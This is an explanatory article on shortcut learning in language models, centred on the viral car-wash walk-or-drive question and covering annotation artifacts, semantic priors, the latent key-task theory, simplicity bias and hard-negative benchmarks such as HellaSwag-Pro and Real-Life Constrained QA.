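# Shortcut learning in language models: answering from familiar associations instead of the situation described

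## What it means to answer from association rather than from the situation

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system learns a rule that gives the right answer to most examples but for the wrong reason, so the rule fails when circumstances change. In language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, a common form is giving the answer that usually goes with the words in a question, even though a fact about the particular case rules that answer out.

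The best-known example spread across social media in February 2026. A user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An assistant can reach that answer by considering only the distance, since 50 metres is short and people walk short distances. But the user's goal requires driving, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) prints replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that reason from the distance at some length. One reply calls the question trickier than it sounds but still recommends walking unless the user has trouble getting about.

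The wording of the car wash question differs between studies, which makes their scores hard to compare. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, puts the car wash 100 metres away. Wu and colleagues add that the distance is from the user's home, which makes it more likely that the car is at home too. In the version that Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the user wants to go to a car wash but never mentions washing a car, so one could defend the answer "walk" on a literal reading.

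### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Those probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict missing or upcoming tokens across an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and also much about which things usually go together. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as labeled sentence pairs or example conversations with a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chat models usually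 go through all three stages.

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities often work with their logarithms. The log-probability of an answer is 0 if the model gives it a probability of 100%, and falls further below 0 the less likely the answer is. If a model gives "walk" a probability of 88% and "drive" 12%, the log-probabilities are about −0.13 and −2.12. The difference of about 2 measures how strongly the model leans towards "walk". Li and colleagues use this difference as their score for models whose inner workings are public.

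Most users see only an answer that the software has sampled from the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely. At temperature 1, the model above answers "drive" in about 12 runs out of 100. At 0.7, which Li and colleagues used for their sampled tests, it does so in 5 or 6, and close to 0 it almost never does. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is sampled too.

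### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

The usual definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who describe shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of scoring. They illustrate the definition with a toy experiment in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

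At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on new pictures of the same kind, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule a model learned. Statisticians call these test items independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are sampled in the same way from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test changes something systematically. For example, randomly varying the size of the shapes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and moving them around makes the location rule fail.

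Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new items of the same kind. Shortcuts also work on those new items but fail on systematically different ones, while the intended solution works on both. They admit that what counts as intended is a human judgement, since nothing in the star and moon pictures marks shape as the proper basis for the answer. The model's design also limits which rules it can learn. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used location at all.

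The same pair of tests works for text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses accuracy on i.i.d. items to check that a model can learn the task, then uses o.o.d. accuracy and the share of answers that match the shortcut to find out which rule it learned. Without the i.i.d. check, a low o.o.d. score might only mean that the model had learned nothing.

Outsiders cannot make this clean division for a commercial chat model. The developers train on a large part of the public internet and seldom publish a full list of the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which test items resemble it. A shortcut can still be defined without reference to the training data, as a decision rule that gives right answers on ordinary test items but fails when the cue it relies on no longer indicates the correct answer.

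### Cues in one dataset and associations from pretraining

The word "shortcut" refers to two different things. Research on language began with one of them, cues peculiar to a single labelled dataset. The usual task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build the large training sets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Workers in a hurry fall into habits, such as adding "not" to a sentence to contradict it.

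Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much those habits revealed about the correct label. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not do inference without the premises, yet it picked the right label for 67% of the SNLI dataset and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. They then retested three good inference systems on only the items this classifier got wrong. The best of the three fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test to 72.7%, which suggests that it had learned something beyond the cues but that the cues contributed a good deal to its score on the full test.

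Word overlap is the other classic cue. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and all the hypothesis's content words appear in the premise. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the overlap is the same but the hypothesis no longer follows. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training set where the rule "high overlap means entailment" gives the right label and 261 where it gives the wrong one. They tested four systems trained on that set, including BERT, a 2018 Google model designed to be pretrained once and then fine-tuned for each task. On items where the overlap rule fails, accuracy was under 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got none of the subject-object swaps right, although other tests had shown that it could tell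 subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure largely to the training set, which did too little to train the model to use this ability.

Naturally occurring cues can be hard to separate from other features of the text, so Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted their own in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They inserted the word "honestly" into restaurant and business reviews, always in five-star reviews, never in one-star reviews, and at intermediate rates in between. BERT fine-tuned on these reviews scored 63% on a test set with the same pattern and 36% on one with the pattern reversed. The more recent *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose suspicious patterns in a dataset, each with a short piece of code that checks any text for the pattern.

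The car-wash answer comes from an association between short distances and walking that chat models pick up from ordinary text, where it is common and usually correct, rather than from a labelled dataset. *Are Rotten Apples Edible?* (Do and Pavlick, 2021) is an early study of this second type of shortcut in the BERT family. The models were told that someone had called an apple delicious or rotten, and they filled in a blank to say whether it was therefore edible or inedible. BERT is pretrained to fill in blanks, so the test needed no labelled training set that could have introduced a cue. The larger BERT model chose correctly in 89.8% of the cases where the usual association held and in 18.4% of the exceptions, while people scored around 90% on both. The drop is this large partly because Do and Pavlick selected the items against this same model. Other models in the family had rather different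 associations.

A semantic prior is a model's learned tendency to prefer an answer because it commonly goes with the words in the question. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) made influential use of the term. Its prompts included worked examples with flipped labels, such as a positive review labeled "negative". The experiment scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt should do worse than guessing. The largest models did, while GPT-3 models dropped only to the level of guessing and small models kept to their prior. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), about half of small models' answers on two sets of film reviews matched the inverted labels, roughly what guessing would give. The paper also reports that small models override their priors at a rate of exactly zero, but this is weak evidence because the rate counts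 only answers that match both the true label and the inverted label, and no answer can match both when the two are opposites.

The two lines of research met when chat models arrived. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ran the old inference tests on GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, Llama 2 and other models, all long since superseded. Without any worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered all the word-overlap items that BERT had failed. But its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. That looks like the old negation cue, but it probably doesn't account for the whole drop. Strange text seems to lower accuracy by itself, since GPT-4 also did worse when they added "and red is red" five times or rewrote the premise in biblical English.

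The two types of association need different fixes. A link between "not" and "contradiction" is an accident of how one dataset was made, and a model loses nothing if it is removed. But a model without the knowledge that apples are edible or that people walk short distances would be worse at nearly everything. The aim there is to keep the association and have the model override it when the situation described requires a different answer.

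### Constraints stated in the prompt and constraints implied by the goal

A situational constraint is a fact about the case at hand that decides which answer is right, and it should override the association. In some prompts, the constraint is explicit. Hu and colleagues describe a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The "did not" rules out Einstein, but the mention of relativity still suggests his name. The car-wash question, by contrast, omits where the car has to be, so the model has to infer this constraint from the goal before it can use it.

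Stated and implied constraints make different demands, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other. When the constraint is stated, the model must give enough weight to a sentence in the prompt. It may still need outside knowledge (in the physicist example, that Einstein formulated special relativity). When the constraint is implied, the model must also notice that something is missing, and there are many things it could check. Wu and colleagues also test a variant in which neither option is good. For example, a user plans to carry water with a slotted spoon, and the model should point out the problem instead of computing the number of trips.

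### Hard negatives and minimal pairs

Testing both kinds of constraint requires items on which the association and the right answer differ. Such an item is a hard negative, a term from the training of search systems. In contrastive training, a search model learns to score passages that answer a query above passages that do not. Each step gives the model a matching pair and several non-matching ones, called negatives, and adjusts it so that the match scores higher. Random negatives soon stop improving the model because they are too easy to reject, such as a passage on tax law when the query is about the diet of jaguars. A passage on the fuel consumption of Jaguar cars is harder to reject because it shares a word and a theme with the query, so the model has to learn a finer distinction.

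In testing, a hard negative is a wrong option, or a whole test item, built so that the familiar association points to the wrong answer. To ensure this, Do and Pavlick first gave BERT the bare sentence about the apple and kept the item only if the model preferred "edible". Hu and colleagues wrote tempting wrong options based on a collection of word associations. Wu and colleagues went further, keeping and rewriting items according to whether a strong model failed on them. They say that a set made this way exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often the failures occur in everyday use.

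A minimal pair is two versions of an item that differ by one small edit which changes the correct answer. The delicious apple and the rotten apple form a minimal pair, as do two scenarios from Li and colleagues in which changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint and reverses the action that human raters prefer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) comes close to this with 30 well-known riddles and altered versions of them. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which counting the days is enough to explain. A model that answers both versions of a minimal pair alike is evidently not using the word that changed.

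### What one wrong answer leaves open

Suppose a model answers "walk" to the car-wash question. A shortcut would explain it, but so would several other things.

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant fact, which is unlikely for questions about car washes but quite possible for questions about obscure scientists. A knowledge probe, a separate question about the fact itself, helps to check this. Occasionally the wrong answer itself shows that the model had the fact. On a page where the company Opper AI collects replies to the car wash question, Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, chooses walking but mentions in passing that driving would bring along the car that needs the wash.

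The wrong answer may also have been bad luck. A model that usually answers "drive" will sometimes answer "walk" because the software samples its answers. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the user felix089 asked each model the same question ten times, and GPT-5 got it right seven times. Someone who had asked only once could have concluded either that GPT-5 can answer the question or that it can't. Repeating the question measures how often the error occurs, but even a high error rate does not show the cause. Testing for the cause requires changing the cue, such as the distance, and checking whether the errors change with it.

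The answer "walk" may instead have been a reasonable default, the best guess when the prompt leaves something open. If the car is already at the car wash, the user should walk. Few people would read the question that way, but the prompt doesn't rule it out, and that reading is easy to defend in the version that doesn't mention washing a car. If the prompt adds that the car is dirty and parked at home, a model using a sensible default will change its answer to "drive", while a model relying on a shortcut will still answer "walk".

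More than one of these explanations can apply at once, since a model with a strong semantic prior can also be unlucky. A single right answer is just as ambiguous. One model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be at the car wash, while another may, as Li and colleagues point out, have merely learned that driving is the safe reply to walk-or-drive questions. When asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, only the second model still recommends driving.

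## Theory: why a common association can outweigh a fact in the prompt

A theory of the car-wash error has to explain why the association between short distances and walking outweighs the language model's knowledge of what a car wash is for. The most detailed attempt starts from how often each pattern occurs in the pretraining text. Another theoretical model describes the effect of extra numbers in the prompt, and an older line of research is about which features a network learns most easily.

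### The latent key-task model

Hu and colleagues treat a model as reaching an answer through two hidden inferences. The model first identifies a key, a salient pattern in the prompt such as "50 meters". It then uses the key to retrieve a task, a familiar kind of problem such as choosing how to cover a distance. A key and a task together make a path, and each path favours some answers over others. Hu and colleagues offer this as an abstraction and do not claim to have found keys or tasks inside a network.

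Several paths can be active at once. The probability that the model gives answer y to prompt z is a weighted sum over all of them:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

The sum runs over every path, where a path is a pair of a key k and a task t. The first factor is the path's weight given the prompt. The second is the path's confidence in y, which is the probability of answer y if the model followed that path alone.

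Pretraining sets the starting weights. A key's prior is its share of all the keys in the training text, and a task's prior is the share of that key's occurrences that involve the task. Multiplying the two gives the prior of the path from the key to the task. If short distances made up 2% of all keys, and 40% of their occurrences involved choosing how to travel, that path would have a prior of 0.8%.

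The main theorem compares a correct path with a shortcut path, which by definition has the higher prior. It needs these assumptions:

- The two paths carry nearly all the weight.
- The prompt does not change the relative weights of the two keys, or of the two tasks once the model has settled on a key.
- Each path almost never produces the other path's answer, and the shortcut path is at least as confident in its answer as the correct path is in its own.

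The odds of the shortcut answer against the correct one are then at least roughly

(prior of shortcut path ÷ prior of correct path) × (confidence of shortcut path ÷ confidence of correct path)

The first ratio is at least 1 by Hu and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, and the second is at least 1 by assumption, so the shortcut answer is at least as likely as the correct one. The algebra is short, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

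Hu and colleagues also leave a correcting factor out of their proof, on the grounds that it is bounded and does not depend on the prompt. But the factor need not be close to 1, so omitting it can matter. Suppose the two keys are equally common, the shortcut task makes up 80% of the shortcut key's occurrences, the correct task makes up 10% of the correct key's, and neither task ever occurs with the other key. The formula gives the shortcut path odds of 8 to 1. But if only these two tasks are considered, each key can retrieve only its own task, so the odds should be even.

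The theory allows for two kinds of error. In key-selection bias, the model follows the wrong cue, as when "50 meters" outweighs "car wash". In task-retrieval bias, the model has the right cue but retrieves the wrong relation. In the Fermi-or-Einstein question, the common relation "formulated special relativity" can outweigh the rarer "did not formulate special relativity". The distinction is loose, since Hu and colleagues also explain the Einstein case by a dominant key. The formula multiplies the two priors, so the odds are the same under either explanation.

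### How much depends on the prompt's evidence

Suppose the prior odds favour the shortcut path by 8 to 1, so that it has 8/9 of the weight and the correct path has 1/9. The shortcut path gives "walk" with probability 0.9, and the correct path gives "drive" with probability 0.8. The model answers "walk" with probability 8/9 × 0.9, or about 0.80, and "drive" with probability 1/9 × 0.8, or about 0.09. The shortcut answer is therefore about nine times as likely as the correct one, and the remaining 0.11 goes to other replies.

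The result can change if the prompt changes the weights. If the user adds that the car is covered in mud, and this favours the correct path by a factor of 20, the odds of the shortcut path fall from 8 to 0.4. The odds of "walk" against "drive" are then 0.4 × 0.9/0.8, or 0.45, and the model answers "drive" with probability 0.57 and "walk" with probability 0.26. Any evidence stronger than 9 to 1 would have reversed the result, so the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the prompt providing almost no evidence for the correct path.

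A second theorem gives a minimum for the total variation distance between such a model and an ideal predictor. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. The theorem shows that the distance is at least half the sum of the model's lead for the shortcut answer and the ideal predictor's lead for the correct answer. In the first version of the example, the model's lead is 0.71. If the ideal predictor gives "drive" 0.95 and "walk" 0.05, its lead is 0.90, so the distance is at least 0.81. We can't infer the cause of the error from this bound, because it would be the same if the model had never learned what a car wash is.

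Real prompts do seem to shift the weights. In seven models with publicly available parameters, Li and colleagues found that the car-wash constraint lowered the log-odds of walking by 2.0 to 10.1, which divides the odds by about 7 to 24,000. These are the odds of answers, not of hidden paths, but the drop would be hard to explain if the prompt had no effect on the weights.

Hu and colleagues have two replies. The first is that the assumption describes only cues that rarely occurred together in pretraining. The model then has no learned rule for weighing one against the other and relies on how common each is. If the cues often occurred together, the model may have learned which one matters in which context, and it may avoid the error. This would suggest that models trained after the car-wash question spread online could get it right and still fail on less famous questions. But this reply is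 only a partial answer, because a model can lack a rule for two particular cues and still get useful evidence from the rest of the prompt.

Their second reply, in an appendix, is a version of the theorem in which evidence in the prompt can multiply the weight of any path by a factor between 1/B and B. At most, the prompt divides the shortcut path's weight by B and multiplies the correct path's weight by B, which shifts the odds toward the correct path by a factor of B². The shortcut is certain to keep the greater weight if its prior odds exceed B². For B = 3, that means prior odds above 9 to 1. The evidence in the example shifts the odds by a factor of 20, which requires a B of at least 4.5. The shortcut's prior odds of 8 to 1 are then too low for the theorem to guarantee that it keeps the greater weight.

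This version is more believable but harder to test, because nobody has measured B for any model. Without a value for B, the theory is compatible with both "walk" and "drive".

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, instead treats the prompt as something that can change the weights, including in the wrong direction. It adds a second ratio to the prior odds, which compares how strongly the question's words were associated with each key in pretraining. One prompt describes a musician on the Warner Bros. Records label who was not associated with the act All-Stars, and asks whether this is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The second fact rules out Clapton. The label fits both men, but if pretraining text links it more closely to Clapton, mentioning it still favours him.

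To look for such links, Tong and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, describe each of two candidates, and counted how often a keyword from the question came up. On questions the model had answered wrongly, the keyword appeared about 34 percentage points more often in descriptions of the candidate it was linked to than in descriptions of the other. On questions it had answered correctly, the difference was 32 points. The associations were evidently strong in both cases, so their strength alone does not predict an error. Tong and colleagues conclude that the logical evidence outweighs the association when the model is right. That is plausible, but they infer it from the model's answers and did not measure the logical evidence separately.

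### Whether frequency causes the errors

Hu and colleagues tested commercial models whose training text is secret. They say that they did not measure the pretraining frequencies and cannot identify them as the only cause of any error. Any study of a closed model has much the same limitation, so the direct evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on two kinds of artificial statements. The two kinds shared most of their tokens, and a short distinguishing part determined the correct ending. One kind outnumbered the other by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The researchers measured how often a model gave the common ending to a prompt of the rare kind, relative to how often it completed the common kind correctly. This error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, so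 going from 2:1 to 10:1 added about as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. Errors were also more frequent when the distinguishing part was a smaller share of the prompt.

The training data contained no false statements, so bad data cannot explain these errors. The direction of the result supports the key-task model, but the shape differs a little because, with fixed evidence, the odds formula gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight only in the middle. Zhang and colleagues also found more errors in larger models, and the key-task model has no term for model size. They report the same frequency effect in OLMo, a model whose developers published its training text.

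Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people, gave both people in each pair several facts in common, and varied how much more often the training text linked one of those facts to one person than to the other. They then continued training the last four layers of each existing model on this text and measured how far mentioning the fact shifted the model towards the person more often linked to it, in average log-probability per token.

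| Model | No difference in exposure | Largest difference in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Frequency affected all three models, but its effect was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2, and the theory does not explain that gap. Continued training on invented people also differs greatly from ordinary pretraining, so the experiment shows that frequency can create such preferences but not how many everyday errors it causes.

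Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which suggests that the errors depend on the link between a person and an attribute rather than on the person's overall fame. The popularity of a question's subject does seem to matter, however. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions for LLaMA-3-8B by the Wikipedia page views of their subject. Errors that it classed as driven by association made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. These findings are compatible because a model must be trained on a good deal of text about a subject before it can form misleading associations with it, but the more famous of two candidates need not have the stronger link to the fact in question.

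### Numbers as competing signals

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler model for questions whose premise cannot work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. Each question starts with some evidence, μ, in favour of noticing the problem, and each irrelevant number in the prompt adds a load, λ, against noticing it. The probability that the language model notices the problem and declines is a logistic function of μ minus the total load, so each irrelevant number multiplies the odds by e^(−λ).

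Suppose μ is 2 and every number has a load of 0.5. The model detects the problem 88% of the time with no numbers, 50% with four, and 27% with six, the average in the test set. Each added number lowers the probability by at most a quarter of its load, which is 12.5 percentage points here. The drop is largest when the probability is near 50%.

In this model an extra number can never help, but only because Wu and colleagues assume that no load is negative. Some numbers plausibly do help. In one of their own examples, which involves lighting a lighter at a depth of 50 metres, the depth reveals that the plan will fail. They acknowledge that real distractors differ in content and can interact with the question in ways the model leaves out.

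The test results go in the predicted direction. On average, the 12 models tested in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, noticed and declined a smaller share of problems as the count of numbers rose. This held for all four types of impossible premise. However, the test compares different questions, and those with more numbers may be harder for other reasons. Adding numbers one at a time to the same question would be a better test.

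On a log-odds scale, the two theories look similar because both add up considerations for and against the correct answer. In the key-task model, the strength of a distraction comes from training frequencies, whereas Wu and colleagues leave its source open. Their model therefore describes how distractions accumulate but does not explain why a number distracts.

### Simplicity bias

The older explanation is about how networks are trained. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reduces a network's errors in small steps. If an easy feature already predicts most answers, the network soon makes few errors, and further training does little to teach it a harder feature. Researchers call this preference for simple rules "simplicity bias".

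Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets whose features could be ranked by simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. One dataset stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle. Every image in one class showed a zero and a car, and every image in the other showed a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images. The network did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled but just as well as before when the vehicles were, which showed that it had ignored the vehicles.

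They also found that networks could rely on the simplest feature even when more complex ones were better predictors. This happened on an artificial dataset where the simplest feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the more complex ones allowed 100%.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how available it is, which the experimenters controlled by amplifying the feature in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the less predictive feature, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), one family of image networks relied on shape even though it had learned colour first, so a network does not always rely on the feature it learns first.

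The most direct challenge is *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), which used the same kind of digit-and-picture collage and changed only the activation function, the mathematical function that each unit of a network applies to its input. With the standard function, the network relied mostly on the digits, but other functions could shift that reliance to either half of the collage. The bias therefore isn't an inevitable result of gradient descent, but it is persistent, since the network still came to rely mainly on the simple feature after enough training.

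Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will move on to a harder feature. They compare learning to compressing the training data into a rule plus the corrections it needs, with the shortest total length as the goal. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits of corrections per example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The complex rule gives the shorter total after 2,250 examples. In their experiments, networks changed features in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

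This idea connects simplicity with frequency. If nearly all short trips in the training text are on foot, a rule that ignores the purpose of the trip is rarely wrong, and a model takes much longer to benefit from learning a more complex rule. The connection is speculative for language models, because these experiments used small networks with artificial data or images. Researchers can easily count the pieces of a decision boundary in such experiments, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the rule that a car must be at the car wash. Simplicity bias is a better fit for cues in a labelled dataset, such as the link between "not" and "contradiction", where an easy feature and a hard one both predict the labels.

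### What would count against each account

| Account | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent key-task model | With the prompt held fixed, errors increase as the shortcut pattern becomes more common in training relative to the correct one. | Changing that ratio in training leaves the errors as they were. |
| Signal competition | Adding an irrelevant number to a question never makes the model more likely to notice the problem. | Some irrelevant numbers reliably help. |
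| Simplicity bias | When an easy and a hard feature predict the training answers equally well, the network relies on the easy one. | Networks of the usual design regularly rely on the hard one. |

The accounts also differ on what the model has learned. Under the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues observed, the network is insensitive to the harder feature, so rewording a question should not make the network use it. In the key-task model, the correct path exists but has too little weight. If a model can use a constraint when asked about it separately, it has learned that constraint, and an account based on simplicity bias would have to explain why the model ignores it in other settings.

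A small change to the car-wash question could help distinguish between the first two accounts. If the user writes that the car wash is "just across the road", the prompt contains no number, but the association between short trips and walking is as strong as before. Signal competition predicts that the model will answer correctly more often than with "50 meters". The key-task model predicts little improvement, unless the phrase "50 meters" has an unusually strong link to walking.

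## Hard-negative question sets and how models score on them

The car-wash question shows that a model can make this kind of error. Researchers need large sets of hard negatives to find out which models make it and on what other questions. Some use a program to search for wrong options that fool a model. Others write trick questions by hand, or start from records of which words people associate with each other.

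### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering uses one model to make a test harder for others. It became popular with SWAG, a 2018 dataset in which the test-taker reads the start of a scene and picks the most plausible of four endings. The builders used one program to generate many wrong endings for each scene and trained a second, the discriminator, to tell them from the real one. They then replaced the wrong endings that the discriminator identified easily, retrained it and repeated the process.

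This made SWAG hard for models like the discriminator, but not for better ones. BERT came close to human accuracy within months, so some of the same researchers built HellaSwag in 2019 with a stronger generator and BERT as the discriminator. For WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles from the same year, researchers discarded whole items instead of replacing options. They dropped an item if simple classifiers could usually predict its answer from a numerical summary of its text.

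In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used chat models for the same purpose when they built a Chinese HellaSwag of 12,000 questions. One model rewrote the wrong endings, and several others tried to answer the new versions. If a rewritten ending misled them, it replaced the old one, unless human annotators also found it too hard to reject. The team repeated this until the Chinese questions were about as hard for models as the English ones, replacing 2,451 questions in total.

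Filtering of this kind is good at removing giveaways, such as crowd workers' habit of writing "not" in contradictions, but it does not show why the remaining options are hard. A model may choose a wrong ending because of a strong association, or because the ending is ambiguous or oddly phrased, so an item that remains after filtering does not necessarily involve a shortcut.

### Changing the question around a known fact

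*HellaSwag-Pro* also tests whether a model that answers an ordinary HellaSwag question can still use the same knowledge when the question changes. The team wrote seven variants of each of 1,600 questions and tested 41 models from 2024 or earlier on them. In one original question, a lady bends down at a barbell and grabs the pole. The correct ending is that she lifts the weight over her head. One variant rewords the scene, and another asks why she did it. In a third, she remembers that she forgot her gloves and postpones the workout, so the correct answer is that none of the endings fits.

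| | Original questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% | 69.6% |

Rewording caused little trouble. The hardest variant by far adds a negation, so the model has to complete "The lady will not". Average accuracy on this variant was 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models mostly chose an ending that would have suited the scene without the negation.

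The scoring method contributes to this result, which looks like the effect of a strong association. For the open models, which made up nearly all of the 41, the software computed how probable each ending was as a continuation of the text, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, without asking the model for an answer. People who write "The lady will not" usually go on to name something she might well have done. A model that predicts text well will therefore give a lower probability to the absurd ending that the answer key requires.

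Another difficult variant edits the scene so that a formerly wrong ending becomes right, which makes the original and edited questions close to a minimal pair. In the paper's example, the lady decides against lifting the barbell, and the answer marked correct is that she instead "swings and lands in her arms". That is hardly better than the rival option, "pulls the barbell forward". People did well, so most of the answers marked correct must be less odd than this one.

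### The car-wash test of February 2026

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) required each model to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model the same question ten more times, and GPT-5 answered correctly seven times.

| Right answers out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
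| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five with perfect scores were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, all of which have since had successors. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's score is surprising because it is a small, older model and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got only four right. Its answers may have been based on the situation described, but a model that generally tended to answer "drive" would have had the same score.

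The share of right answers stayed about the same with repetition, at 11 out of 53 (21%) on the first run and 106 out of 530 (20%) on the next ten, although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The lower count comes from requiring a right answer on every run. Ten runs are also too few to separate a reliable model from a fairly good one. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of getting all ten right, and a model that is right 20% of the time has the same chance of getting all ten wrong.

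Some models gave the right answer for reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Sonar and Sonar Pro, two models from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on the first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. Sonar made the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

The data-collection company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better and 46 did worse (the post gives 48, but its table shows 46). Careless clicking can't easily explain the errors, because 57% of the participants would have had to click at random to produce this result if everyone else chose "drive". Some people evidently make the same mistake as the models, at least when they answer quickly.

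Wunderlich published the test on the website of Opper AI, which sells access to many models through a single service, along with tools for adding context to prompts. The post ends by suggesting added context as a remedy, so the company has a commercial interest in the finding that models are unreliable, though it offers the data from every run for download.

A greater problem for anyone repeating the test now is that the question is famous, so a new model may reproduce the answer from its training text. New questions with the same structure are a better check. Scores on them can differ from the original result even when the answer has not leaked into the training text. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten car-wash runs but scored 73% on five similar questions in another test set, BrainBench.

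### Real-Life Constrained QA

Hu and colleagues built Real-Life Constrained QA, a set of 500 two-option questions. They started from Small World of Words (SWOW), a psychological study in which people read a cue word and gave the first words that came to mind. They took the most common first responses as candidate shortcuts and sorted them into eight templates for situations where the obvious action fails, for example because a vehicle has to come along or because a digital copy cannot replace a physical object.

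GPT turned the templates into short first-person scenarios, and Claude proofread them. The researchers then removed weak items by hand, including those where both options were defensible or the constraint was too explicit.

One of the resulting items concerns the inspection of a utility trailer. The user says that the clearance tag is ready and that a tester is waiting at the pad to try out the breakaway switch and the brake battery, then asks whether to tow the trailer there or go on foot. The right answer is to tow it, because both parts are on the trailer and the tester can't test either until it arrives. The tag, however, makes this sound like an errand that one can do on foot. The item has the same kind of presence constraint as the car-wash question, but the prompt gives no distance, and a model has to know a little about trailers to notice the constraint, such as that a breakaway switch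 applies the trailer's brakes if it comes loose.

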